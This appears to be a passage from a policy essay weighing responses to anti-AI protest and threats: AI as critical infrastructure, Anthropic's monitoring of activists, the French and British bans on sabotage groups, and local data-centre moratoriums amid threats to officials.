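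Some American groups want the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, alongside dams, nuclear plants and hospitals. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued for this in August 2026 on the grounds that nearly every other critical sector now relies on AI. Boguslaw (2026) reports in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that the designation would let companies and federal agencies exchange more information about American citizens. His sources expect it to be used largely to monitor AI's critics.

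A government could require companies to guard their data centres and plan for failures, as Germany does with its power companies, without giving them a channel for reporting protesters.

### How Anthropic tracks threats

AI companies have good reason to protect their staff. The document that police attribute to the man accused of attacking Altman's home listed names and addresses. In an investigation published in September 2026, Boguslaw drew on a podcast interview with some of Anthropic's security managers and on an advertisement for an "enterprise intelligence specialist". The job pays between $180,000 and $230,000 and involves tracking and investigating global threats. The advertisement lists activism among these threats, along with terrorism, crime and foreign states that target AI companies.

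In the podcast, recorded in 2025, one manager recalled an executive's visit to a large city where activists were planning a protest. Samdesk, a company that monitors risks for Anthropic, gave about an hour's warning that the protest would start early, and staff took the executive into a hotel through a service entrance. Another manager said the company wanted to move from reactive to "proactive and predictive" work. Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach.

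Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's questions. It had told The Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks "concerning behavior over time" to notice early when someone is becoming more dangerous. The newspaper found that Anthropic's security team was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it reported to police. This suggests the tracking identifies some of the right people, but no one can judge its accuracy without knowing how many others the company tracks who are never involved in an incident.

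Taking an executive through a side door does not harm the protesters at the front, but keeping files on people because they organise protests would be much harder to justify. It is unclear from the advertisement whether the specialist will monitor only activists who threaten someone. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by publishing its rule for deciding whom to monitor.

In a case from August 2026, Anthropic told San Francisco police that a man had written to its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a semi-automatic rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The man told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking. Anthropic refused to show police the messages, citing its policy. A company should be able to report an apparent death threat, and it is reasonable to protect users' conversations unless a court orders their release, but doing both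 left the police unable to check the accusation.

Companies also have an incentive to report too many people. In Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, a legal expert says that AI companies face more pressure to "over-disclose" as public hatred of them grows. If a company fails to report someone who later commits an attack, the public will blame it, but few people will hear about a needless report.

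Guards and fences protect buildings without anyone having to guess which critics are dangerous, but this ordinary security seems to receive less generous funding. In September 2026 the guards who patrol OpenAI's and Anthropic's offices authorised a strike over pay. Their union's president asked who could survive in San Francisco on $22 an hour, about $46,000 a year for full-time work.

### Bans on whole groups

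France and Britain have each tried to ban a group that used sabotage. Les Soulèvements de la Terre (Earth Uprisings) is a French environmental network that opposes projects such as large irrigation reservoirs. The French government dissolved it by decree in June 2023, three months after violent clashes between protesters and police at a reservoir site in Sainte-Soline. A 2021 law allowed the government to dissolve groups that incite violence against property as well as people.

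The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, suspended the decree that August and annulled it in November. It agreed that the network had incited violence against property but found dissolving it disproportionate. The attempt to dissolve it seems to have won the network sympathy, since more than 100,000 people signed a statement of support and local committees formed around the country.

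In June 2025 members of Palestine Action, a group that damaged the property of arms companies supplying Israel, broke into a British air base and sprayed paint into the engines of two military aircraft. Parliament approved a ban on the group under terrorism law, and from 5 July anyone who joined it or invited support for it risked up to 14 years in prison.

By the end of the year police had arrested more than 2,000 people, mostly for holding signs in support of the group. On one day in August they arrested 532, about half of whom were 60 or older. In February 2026 the High Court ruled that the ban was unlawful, partly because it interfered disproportionately with free speech and assembly. The judges left it in force while the government appealed.

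These arrests are evidence of a backlash, but many of the people holding signs may have been defending free speech more than sabotage. Neither case shows whether a ban reduces sabotage. A ban might scare off donors and organisers, or push a few committed members into secrecy. Britain had already dealt with the campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences by jailing its organisers for specific crimes, without banning the group.

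A ban would do little against a leaderless network such as the Volcano Group. Stop AI would be much easier to ban because its leaders are public, but it forbids violence and has reported one of its own founders to the police. If membership were a crime, worried members could not warn anybody without incriminating themselves.

### Would regulation and local consent help?

Abrams wants governments to respond to the public's concerns as well as to threats. In June 2026 she counted 14 states considering moratoriums on data centres, and suggested that such measures might ease some of the pressure behind the violence. She points to low public trust, and in one survey only 15 per cent of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. But trust in the American government has been falling for decades, while attacks over AI are recent and rare, so distrust alone cannot explain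 them.

Recent events offer her only weak support. By August 2026 more than 500 local restrictions on data centres were in force, according to Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects*, yet online threats had stayed high since April. This does not prove that restrictions fail, because councils are most likely to pass them where people are already angry. In Marshall, Michigan, police warned councillors of a credible death threat less than two weeks after the council approved a one-year moratorium. Nobody knows whether the sender was for or against data centres.

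Tyrone Township, also in Michigan, had a moratorium and no data centre in development. It still received abuse and threats from around the country after a video showed officials refusing to say whether they had signed confidentiality agreements with a developer. In Scripps News' *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, the township's supervisor, Greg Carnes, concedes that officials could simply have answered no. His experience suggests that candour matters as well as policy, and that a local decision may not satisfy strangers who saw a clip online.

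The Midlands Luddites are better evidence, because they largely stopped after most employers agreed to pay more. Someone who leaves a note reading "No data centers" might also have a demand that a council could meet or put to a vote, unlike the anarchists at Meudon or someone who fears extinction.

Giving way to death threats can encourage more of them, so the timing of concessions also matters. In Salix, Iowa, a town of about 300 people, the council postponed a vote on a moratorium after threats, then rejected the moratorium by three votes to two. Councillor Gene Monk had wanted a year of research followed by a public vote. A state could require a public vote on every large data centre before anyone knows where the next one will go, so that no town appears to be rewarding a threat.

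Some councils have instead given residents fewer chances to speak. Officials in Emporia, Kansas, moved two meetings online and dropped public comment after threats, although the mayor said the threats did not seem to come from local people. The officials had to protect themselves, but the residents who lost their chance to speak probably hadn't threatened anyone. Emporia could have kept taking comments by video or in writing.
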